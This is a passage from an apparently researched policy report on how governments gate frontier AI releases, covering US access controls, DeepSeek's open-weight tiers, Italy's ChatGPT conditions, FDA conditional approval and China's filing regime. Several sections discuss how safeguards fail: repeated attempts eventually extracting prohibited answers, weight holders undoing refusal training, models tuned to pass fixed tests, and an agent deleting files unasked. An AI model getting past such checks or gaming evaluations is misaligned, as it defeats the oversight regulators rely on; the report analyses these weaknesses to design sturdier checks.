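The government's role in choosing users also seems to have grown. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House again denied that it approves releases. By then, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had returned to a limited group of users. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August and found no published criteria for approval.

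More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to release the framework, but it was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". It was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to the document and whether developers may still share their models with foreign governments. On 29 September, Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks, none of which concerns who should get a model first.

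Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, but the charge does not come only from the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the executive order in similar terms on 26 June. The evidence so far is one short preview by a company that calls its participation voluntary, and one suspension under a different law. This shows that the government can influence a release, but it is hard to judge how voluntary the arrangement is until a developer declines a request and the government responds.

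### What twenty organisations can reveal

A quiet first stage is reassuring only if the model has had enough use for trouble to appear. Suppose each use of a model has the same small probability p of causing a serious incident, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no incident in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

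(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 uses without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an independent use. Suppose 20 organisations, the reported size of the group, each give the model to 50 people, who hold 20 sessions a day for the 13 days that the GPT-5.6 preview lasted. The numbers of people and sessions are invented.

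| What counts as one independent use | n | Upper bound on the incident rate, if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| A session | 260,000 | About 1 in 87,000 |
| A person | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| An organisation | 20 | About 1 in 7 |

Sessions are a reasonable unit for faults in the model itself, such as an agent that deletes files without being asked. If the public held 10 million sessions a day after general release, the bound of 1 in 87,000 would still allow about 115 serious incidents daily. The preview would have a 77% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a million sessions, and that fault would then occur about ten times a day after general release.

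Deliberate misuse is better counted by person or organisation than by session, because repeated sessions by employees of one honest security firm are not independent tests of honesty. If only 20 organisations have access and none is found to misuse it, the share of dishonest organisations could still be about one in seven (3/20 gives 15%, and the exact formula about 14%).

The rule also holds only if the developer notices every serious incident. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. Someone who uses a model's answer in an attack months later may leave nothing in the logs that looks like an incident.

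The larger problem, which more time would not solve, is that vetted users differ from later users. Officials choose them because they have reputations to lose and no apparent wish to attack anyone, so their good conduct is poor evidence of what criminals would do. They also use the model for different work, so a preview among security firms reveals little about how it responds to a teenager in distress. This difference helps in one respect, because security specialists test a model's cyber abilities harder than most customers would and may find a dangerous one sooner.

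Regulators can get better evidence of misuse by paying people to attempt it. OpenAI's attacks on its own system and CAISI's tests provided better evidence than observing 20 approved customers could. For accidents and ordinary misuse, a random sample of future customers is more informative than a larger group of vetted ones, so the second stage of the imaginary release uses a waiting list. But some of those customers may be malicious, so the safeguards have to work before anyone in the sample gets access.

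### California's permits for driverless cars

California has had a published sequence of stages for driverless cars since 2018. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits. The first lets a company test on public roads with a trained safety driver at the wheel. The second lets it test with nobody in the driver's seat. To get it, the company must keep a communication link to the cars, give the emergency services a plan for dealing with them, and certify that it has tested them under controlled conditions. The third, for deployment, opens the cars to public use, but only on the roads and in the conditions in which the company has said they can operate. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares.

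Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reached the top of this sequence on 10 August 2023, when the commission allowed it and its competitor Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. It said the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, and the DMV told it the steps required to apply for reinstatement.

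Because the stages already existed, the DMV could send Cruise back to an earlier one without banning it or inventing a new arrangement. Waymo kept operating, so the city still had driverless taxis. Cruise and its customers also knew which permits the company had lost and which it still held. Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 in early July did not have that kind of clarity.

California's rules don't require a company to prove that its accident rate is below a set maximum before it moves up, because proving this would take too much driving. In the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. No test fleet could drive that far before deployment, so a regulator has to let the company advance on weaker evidence and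 rely on being able to send it back.

That reliance is only as good as the regulator's information. The DMV said Cruise did not at first show it the part of the video in which the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this claim. An AI developer that holds all the logs of a preview could similarly leave something out.

### Objections to choosing the first users

Early access is valuable, so whoever allocates it can reward friends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the executive order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic was challenging in court. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner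 before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee.

Defenders of the scheme can rightly reply that somebody always has to choose who gets access first, and that developers left to themselves often favour their largest customers. But a government can do an excluded company more harm than a developer can. Published eligibility rules would restrain both governments and developers. For instance, any operator of a hospital network or a power grid might qualify if it passed a stated security check.

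The missing exit criterion is easier to repair. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Each review would end in one of five results:

- release;
- release with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length while the developer supplies more evidence;
- restriction under a named legal authority.

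The developer would receive written reasons and could appeal to another part of the government.

Officials may object that publishing pass marks would help attackers and encourage developers to train their models for the test. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has long published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. This answers the objection to publishing the threshold and the timetable. Release by default is riskier because it has the same weakness as deemed approval and the main federal testing centre is small. If the government ran out of time, it would need a legal power to hold back a model it still doubted, which the executive order does not provide.

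Large companies also gain from the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House showed the framework to a selected group of companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Newcomers cannot plan for a review if they haven't seen its rules. The best reply is that the framework is aimed at the strongest closed models, so most small developers are not subject to the 30 days. Small customers are still at a disadvantage, because if a large security firm can use a new model two weeks before its smaller competitors, it can sell what it finds in the meantime.

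### Open weights and DeepSeek's policy

A developer can give users access in stages, and return to an earlier stage, only while it runs the model on its own servers. Publishing the weights irreversibly gives everyone access at once, including people who will remove the safeguards and use the model where the developer can't monitor it.

Before publishing a model, the developer can still offer it through its own service for several months, study how people use it and then decide whether to release the weights. The tests for that decision have to cover the model without its safeguards, since some users will remove them. The American framework, if the leaks are accurate, leaves this decision entirely to the developer. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American ones, which makes the exemption easier to defend now than it will be if the gap closes.

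DeepSeek, the Chinese company that publishes some of the most widely used open models, set out its own rules on 3 December 2026. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes a 12-page policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of these risks, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers:

- **L1:** the model ranks below the strongest model in a reference set of open-weight models. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights.
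- **L2:** it equals or exceeds that model but ranks below the world's frontier models. DeepSeek must compare the remaining risk with its red lines, apply strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after publication, and obtain explicit approval from its ethics committee. Before publishing the weights it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release.
- **L3:** it equals or exceeds the frontier models. DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless its analysis leaves a documented margin of safety below the red line.

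DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. Its policy therefore states in advance what would keep a model from the next stage, which the GPT-5.6 preview did not do. The commitment is still self-imposed, and the ethics committee's members, of whom there are at least seven, all come from DeepSeek's own management and teams. 程 observes that how to quantify the margin of safety remains an open question. DeepSeek has shown some willingness to accept outside scrutiny by commissioning 安远AI (Concordia AI) to assess one of its models independently. The results came out on 25 November.

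The tiers also depend on what other companies have already published. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes the L1 test as a comparison of capability, while 程 describes it as a comparison of risk, but either way a competitor's release can change which models qualify. If another company published weights that made serious cyberattacks easier, DeepSeek could place a slightly weaker model in L1 and publish it without the red-line analysis that L2 requires. This could be justified, because a second such model adds less danger when attackers already have the first. DeepSeek also records each model's cumulative contribution to a risk, which might catch the problem. But a regulator that copied the tiers without setting an absolute limit would let the least cautious developer determine what everyone else may publish.

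## Approving on conditions and ordering mitigations

A regulator may be willing to let the general public use a model if the developer first fixes a weakness or keeps certain safeguards running. It can then approve the model on those conditions or, if the model is already on sale and the law allows it, order the same safeguards as mitigations. In either case, the requirements need precise wording, because a developer cannot reliably obey a vague requirement and a regulator will struggle to punish a breach of one.

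### How to write a condition

Suppose a regulator drafts the condition "The developer shall maintain adequate cyber safeguards." The developer and the regulator could disagree in good faith about what is adequate, and a court would have little basis for settling the disagreement. The table shows how the regulator could fix the wording, one decision at a time. The figures are invented.

| Step | What the regulator decides | The dispute this prevents |
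|---|---|---|
| **1. Name the risk** | People without specialist skills get working cyberattacks from the public version of the model | Whether the condition also covers theft of the model |
| **2. Set a threshold** | No more than 5 of 1,000 test attempts produce a working attack | What "adequate" means |
| **3. Say who measures** | A laboratory that the regulator picks, using attempts the developer has not seen | Whose results count, and whether the developer trained the model for the test |
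| **4. Set the deadline** | Before release, then every 90 days | Whether an old result is still good enough |
| **5. Fix the consequence** | Before release, the model waits; afterwards, the developer limits programming functions to customers whose identity it has checked | What the regulator may do about a failed test |
| **6. Say when it ends** | After 12 months, unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons | How long the developer must pay for tests of a risk that may be out of date |

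The condition would then read:

> To keep people without specialist skills from obtaining cyberattacks, a laboratory chosen by the regulator will test the public version of the model before release and every 90 days afterwards, making 1,000 attempts each time to get a working attack from it. The developer must not see the attempts in advance, and must not release the model if more than five succeed. If the model fails a later test, the developer must within 48 hours limit programming functions to customers whose identity it has checked, until the model passes again. This condition ends after 12 months unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons.

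A precise threshold can still be too lenient if it ignores repeated attempts. Five successes in 1,000 is a rate of 0.5% per attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.995ᵏ, or about 5% for 10 attempts and 63% for 200. The regulator could therefore also require the developer to suspend any account after ten blocked attempts. This would help only if the same person could not open another account, so the developer might have to check the identity of all its users.

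The consequence of failing a test should be chosen as carefully as the threshold. If the only penalty is to take the whole model off the market, the regulator has the same credibility problem as with a refusal, and the developer may expect it to overlook the failure. Suspending programming functions for some customers for a week is unpleasant, but a regulator could plausibly do it.

Exact conditions also have a drawback, because a developer can meet the required number without serving the condition's purpose. If attackers find a technique that the laboratory does not try, the model will keep passing its tests. A regulator can guard against this by letting the laboratory vary its attacks between tests and by keeping a general duty of safety alongside the condition.

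### What to require before release

Conditions are harder to impose once a service is running, so developers should have to meet a requirement before release if they can do so on the finished model and a failure would be hard to undo. Testing the safeguards and protecting the weights against theft are obvious candidates.

Other requirements have to come after deployment because laboratory tests cannot establish in advance how often customers will misuse a model or how quickly attackers will learn to get around its filters. The cyber condition above covers both periods by repeating the test before and after deployment.

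Officials under pressure to approve a model may be tempted to postpone an awkward requirement until after release. For a model with open weights, this amounts to dropping the requirement, because the developer no longer controls the model once it is published.

### The EU's power to request mitigations

The European Commission does not approve general-purpose AI models in advance, so it has no approval to attach conditions to. Its nearest equivalent is the power under Article 93(1)(b) of the AI Act to request mitigation measures once an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

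The Act does not define a serious and substantiated concern. "Substantiated" suggests that the Commission must be able to point to findings from the evaluation, while "concern" is less than proof that harm will follow. The wording does not require an infringement, so a developer that had met all its duties could still receive a request if the evaluators found a dangerous ability that its safeguards did not contain. Article 93(1)(a) provides a separate ground for non-compliance with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

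This power is slow to use because the AI Office must complete the whole Article 92 evaluation procedure before the Commission can request any mitigation, such as a filter. The Commission had announced no evaluation by early December 2026, so it had probably not used Article 93(1)(b). Article 93 sets no threshold, deadline or end date for a mitigation, which leaves the Commission to draft nearly all the terms.

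### Which mitigations need retraining

Ziosi and colleagues sort mitigations into four levels: data, model, system and ecosystem. A regulator would be asking very different things of a developer whose model is already on the market, depending on the level. The examples and times in the table are rough illustrations.

| Level | Example | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Remove material on making pathogens from the training data | Usually train a new model, which takes months |
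| **Model** | Teach the existing model to refuse requests for attacks | Train it further and test it again, which takes days or weeks |
| **System** | Filter questions and answers, limit use, check identities or switch off tools | Change the software around the model, which takes hours or weeks |
| **Ecosystem** | Warn software makers of flaws the model can find | Work with other organisations; the model stays the same |

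A regulator in a hurry will start with safeguards in the system around the model. During the GPT-5.6 preview, for example, a larger model reviewed risky conversations, which required no change to GPT-5.6 itself. But GPT-5.6 still had the dangerous ability, so anyone who stole its weights or found a way past the reviewer could use it.

Further training changes the model itself, but often not enough. It can teach the model to refuse requests without removing what it has learned, and someone who holds the weights can often reverse this with a little more training. Removing the dangerous material from the training data is more thorough, but it requires repeating the most expensive part of development, so ordering it would be close to refusing approval.

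EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it may not impose a burdensome measure where a lighter one would work. To defend an order to retrain a model, it would have to show that filters and further training were not enough. It is more practical to set the required result, as in the cyber condition above, and let the developer choose how to reach it. The developer knows its model better than the regulator does, and it cannot later blame a failure on the regulator's choice of method.

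### Italy's nine conditions for ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set conditions for ChatGPT in 2023, three years before Anthropic agreed to conditions for the return of Claude Fable 5. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The Garante opened an inquiry and suspected wider problems, including that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed the service there.

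The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven before the service could return and the other two afterwards. The last column of the table is based on Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision to fine OpenAI.

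| Condition | Due in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 4:** publish a notice on how it uses personal data for training, and show it before people sign up | 30 April | Published a notice, linked it from the sign-up page and showed it to existing users |
| **2 and 6:** let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Provided online forms |
| **3:** let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email; said it was still researching correction |
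| **5:** stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| **7:** ask users' ages and keep out minors | 30 April | Blocked under-13s; admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
| **8:** submit a plan for verifying ages, then carry it out | 31 May for the plan, 30 September to start | Sent a list of options on 31 May; chose an outside company, Yoti, by 29 September |
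| **9:** run an information campaign on radio, television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Arranged a newspaper interview, notices in two newspapers and a web page, without prior agreement |

ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*), two days before the deadline and 29 days after the block. The Garante had asked for tools "at least" for people in Italy, but the changes went further. DW quoted the authority as saying the service had returned "with enhanced transparency and rights for European users".

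The Garante had less success with the media campaign. Three days after the deadline, it objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it, and in June it also judged the company's new proposals inadequate. It had reserved the right to take further urgent action but did not restore the block. In November 2024, nearly 18 months after the deadline, it fined OpenAI €15 million, including €5.68 million for the campaign. OpenAI replied that it had been given little more than a month, had few staff and had at worst misread the order.

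The condition's wording gave OpenAI some room for that defence. It named the media, the purpose and the date, but set no minimum audience or duration and did not say what would happen if the two sides failed to agree on the content. The Garante was more specific when it ordered another campaign in its 2024 decision, though it still set no minimum audience. OpenAI had to submit a plan within 60 days and begin the six-month campaign within 45 days of the Garante approving that plan.

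OpenAI ran no such campaign and lost no money. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) first suspended the fine in return for a guarantee of the full amount, then annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The Irish data protection authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, which made Ireland the lead regulator. The court considered that the Garante should have handed over the case then. PPC Land (2026) reports that other European authorities had handed over theirs. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken privacy law or the campaign condition, although the company had also argued that the penalty for the campaign violated the principle of legal certainty.

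The Garante obtained seven changes in 17 days while the service was blocked. After the service returned, the Garante did not get the media campaign it wanted, and its penalty was overturned. Timing does not explain the whole difference, because publishing a privacy notice is easier than organising a national media campaign. Still, this single case suggests that an authority should require important changes before release if the developer can make them by then. An authority that sets long-running conditions also needs to know that it will still have jurisdiction when they fall due. This is a smaller worry for general-purpose models under the AI Act, because the Commission is the only enforcer and a company cannot change that by opening an office in Dublin.

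### Drugs approved before the evidence is complete

Drug regulators have approved products on conditions for more than thirty years. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, which is an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. As a condition, the company must run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

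Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, credit accelerated approval with giving patients early access to HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug Gleevec. They also cite an estimate that cancer patients had gained 263,000 years of life from it by 2022. Half of the 278 accelerated approvals the FDA granted between 1992 and 2021 became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years.

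Drug companies have often been late with the promised evidence. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported that 54% of 177 follow-up trials for approvals granted from 2012 to July 2021 missed their due date. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule. The most recent count, in Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, was 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. The median delay was about 4.6 months, seven requirements were more than a year late, and one was 59 months late.

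These numbers do not show that the problem has shrunk, because RAPS's figure covers every trial that was ever late, while Dardouri and DiStefano counted only those still overdue on one date. Lateness can be a sign that a drug works less well, since the cancer drugs with the greatest benefits have tended to complete their trials soonest. A company that expects poor results has little reason to finish its trial quickly while the drug is selling.

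The European Union tries to deal with this by granting conditional marketing authorisations for medicines that last only one year. To renew one, the company must apply and report on the studies it still owes. In principle, the company must then show why the drug should stay on the market, but authorities find it hard to let a medicine lapse when patients have no alternative. Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received conditional authorisation in 2014. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023, but the Commission asked it to look again, and the authorisation ended only in March 2025.

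Conditional approval can also lower the standard a product has to meet. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug whose benefits were so uncertain that three of the agency's outside advisers resigned over the decision. Two House committees later suggested that the FDA may have used accelerated approval to get around evidence too weak for full approval. An AI regulator reluctant to refuse a flagship model could use conditions in the same way.

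### Makena and the reform of 2022

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. The original study had shown fewer births before 37 weeks, and the FDA accepted this as a likely sign that the babies would be healthier. A confirmatory trial had started in 2009, but many American doctors and patients were unwilling to risk a placebo, and about three quarters of the roughly 1,700 participants came from other countries.

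The trial results, released in 2019, showed that Makena had neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer used its right to a hearing, which took place two years later. The agency withdrew its approval in April 2023. Doctors could therefore prescribe Makena for about four years after it had failed the trial on which its approval depended.

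The condition had specified a trial and a deadline, but the approval did not end when the trial failed. The FDA could only begin a procedure in which it had to justify withdrawal while the manufacturer kept selling.

Congress changed the FDA's rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the agency may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way when it grants approval. Companies must report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. The agency has since explained that a trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has begun to enrol patients and is progressing towards finishing on time.

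Some evidence supports requiring an early start. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs reached full approval nearly two years sooner when the trial was already running. Companies with promising drugs may be quicker to start trials, so the requirement alone may not save that much time. The requirement would not have helped with Makena, whose trial began before approval. The reform's faster withdrawal procedure addresses that case.

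AI regulators could likewise ask a developer that must study misuse after release to set up the logging and sign a contract with outside researchers beforehand. The FDA's timescale would be harder to copy. Its median of 3.2 years to full approval is longer than most frontier models stay in use, so a study required as a condition of releasing an AI model would have to produce results within weeks or a few months. The FDA also reserves accelerated approval for serious illnesses with few treatments, where patients have reason to accept the uncertainty, whereas a cyberattack carried out with a conditionally approved model would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

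### When the model changes

Developers keep changing their models after approval, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. They train the models further, rewrite their standing instructions, connect new tools or let them work longer on each answer. Suppose a regulator approves version 1.0 on condition that it passes the cyber test, and the developer replaces it with version 1.1 a month later. The developer has complied in full, but the condition no longer has any practical effect because the test results are for a model that is no longer in use.

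The regulator could apply the condition to the service, whichever version it runs, and require new approval for each change. That would close the gap, but the developer would have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous fault. The developer might also hold back improvements for one large release a year, which would be harder to assess than several small ones.

For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can approve some changes in advance. In the same law that reformed accelerated approval, Congress confirmed that the agency may approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the changes the maker intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. For example, the maker of a program that detects tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner.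 If the retrained version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without a new application, but any change outside the plan has to go back to the FDA.

The AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some uses in recruitment and education. Changes that the provider set out in advance, at the first assessment, do not trigger another one. The Act has no such arrangement for general-purpose models, where it would have to cover a much wider range of changes. A regulator might divide them as follows:

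- **Stricter filters and urgent repairs:** the developer makes the change at once and reports it within a day.
- **Further training or new standing instructions:** the new version has to pass the original tests before it replaces the old one.
- **A newly trained model, or tools that let it act on other computers:** the developer submits a new safety case.
- **Publication of the weights:** the plan never covers this irreversible step.

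The tests should compare each version with the limit in the original approval, not with the previous version. Suppose the approval permits five successful attacks out of 1,000, two succeed against the approved model, and the plan allows each update to add one more. After ten updates, 12 attacks could succeed, more than twice the limit, even though every update followed the plan.

The maker of a tumour detector can list nearly everything that might go wrong when the software changes, because the detector has one stated purpose, but nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose model. An update meant to improve the model's programming ability may also make it better at planning biological experiments, and that version would pass under a plan that requires only the cyber test. The developer would need to screen each substantial update for every kind of dangerous ability that concerns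 the regulator, and return to the regulator whenever one had clearly grown.

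## China's filing regime for generative AI

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public tests it against a national standard and submits the results. It then fixes whatever officials object to and resubmits until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issues a filing number. The government calls the procedure a filing rather than a licence, but the company cannot launch until it has the number. Corrections are therefore a normal part of entering the Chinese market, whereas the European Commission has probably never ordered such corrections.

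### Who has to file

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), services must file if they have "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning they could influence what people think or help them organise. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The measures exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public in mainland China, so a bank need not file for a tool that only its staff use.

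A company files with the CAC if it runs its own model. If it only builds an app on a model that someone else has already filed, it registers with the local office instead, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

The regime grew out of older rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms and a 2023 regulation on synthetic text, voices and images. Both already required services that could influence public opinion to file their algorithms, so a chatbot provider may also have to file its algorithms.

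### From self-assessment to filing number

The company first assesses the safety of its own service. It then sends the assessment report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that 325 services had been filed in Beijing by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total.

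Provincial officials read the documents and try the service through test access that the company provides. If they find a gap, they return the application for correction. Once they are satisfied, they pass it to the CAC's headquarters, which runs its own tests and may return the application again.

A company whose model fails doesn't always learn why. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

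The Cyberspace Administration of China then issues a number and adds the service to a public list. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) requires providers to display the model's name and number prominently or on the product page. Providers must also label AI-generated content, monitor what users type and handle complaints.

### The thresholds

Companies base the self-assessment on GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard replaced TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024. "GB/T" marks it as recommended, so it is not binding by itself, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing. They included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, so some of the largest applicants helped write the standard used to assess them.

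The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as pornography and inciting people to overthrow the state. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

To test for these risks, the company needs:

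- at least 2,000 questions that test the content of the model's answers across all 31 risks;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups;
- a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering.

The company must update the question banks every month and the keywords every week. The test includes questions the model should answer, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

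The training data must also pass inspection. The company must reject a source if more than 5% of a random sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It then checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand and at least 10% of the data automatically.

The table applies these limits to an invented text-only chatbot that needs three attempts.

| Test | Limit | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
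|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,000 training items, checked by hand | At least 96% acceptable, so no more than 160 bad items | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 10% of the training data, checked automatically | At least 98% acceptable | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 answers, checked by hand | At least 90% free of the 31 risks, so no more than 100 bad answers | 62 | 70 | 66 |
| 1,000 answers, checked automatically | The same | 85 | 88 | 84 |
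| 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused, so 285 or more | 291 | **283** | 287 |
| 300 questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused, so 15 or fewer | **24** | 9 | 13 |
| Result | Every limit met | Fail | Fail | Pass |

At first the chatbot is too cautious and refuses 24 of the harmless questions, or 8%. The company trains it to answer more, but it then answers 17 of the questions it should refuse, two more than the standard allows. It meets both limits on the third attempt.

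A model can pass a test of 300 sampled questions by luck. One that would refuse only 93% of prohibited questions in the long run has about a 10% chance of refusing 285 or more in a single test. A company that kept drawing new samples could eventually pass without improving its model, so the officials' own tests are a necessary check.

The limits are also too loose for dangerous capabilities. If a model barely meets the 95% requirement, a user who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one prohibited answer. That risk may be tolerable for an offensive remark, which keyword filters can still catch, but not for a working cyberattack.

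After an important update, the company has to repeat the assessment, which the standard describes as an in-house procedure. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded only one change to a filed service's details among more than 1,200 services. Most updates therefore probably never go back to the regulator, although the CAC has not explained which changes it counts.

### How many services have passed

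The CAC had completed 1,245 national filings by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and the 2024 total can be calculated from them by subtraction.

| Period | New filings | Total at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

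Filings rose from 48 in January and February 2026 to 133 in September and October. Local offices had also registered 955 apps and functions built on filed models. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies, since one company can file several services.

The CAC doesn't publish how many companies apply or how long they wait. Chinese lawyers commonly tell clients to allow about three to six months. The rising totals could mean officials have become faster or more companies are applying.

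Regulators still have to police the market despite requiring prior approval. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign, which began in April, dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. This is over six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined. The count may include very small products, but the gap suggests that many developers either never file or stop complying after launch.

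### Refusals and unfinished applications

The CAC's notices list only successful applications, not those refused, abandoned or still pending, so outsiders can't calculate an approval rate. Officials have little need to refuse formally, because they can leave an application open or ask for another correction. A company that hopes to succeed later has good reason not to complain in public.

Apple's wait is the best-documented case. The company announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in 2024. China restricts foreign AI, so Apple could not offer the same version there and turned to Alibaba and Baidu for models. The Information reported in February 2025 that Apple and Alibaba had submitted their features to the CAC. In June, the Financial Times reported that the trade dispute with the United States had stalled the application there.

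The CAC put Apple on its list of approved services on 15 July 2026, about 17 months after the reported submission. The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* reports that Huawei and Xiaomi were on the same list. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) says that Apple had accidentally switched the features on for some Chinese users in March.

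Even then, Apple could not launch without network access permits from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which granted them in the autumn, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). The CAC had approved the service for phones, and a further filing covering Apple's tablets and laptops followed on 9 November, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

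Apple released a test version to developers in early November and has announced a public launch for December. Appleosophy's *Apple Intelligence Is Coming to iPhone in China* (2026) lists live translation, writing tools and photo editing among the first features, but not the new AI version of Siri.

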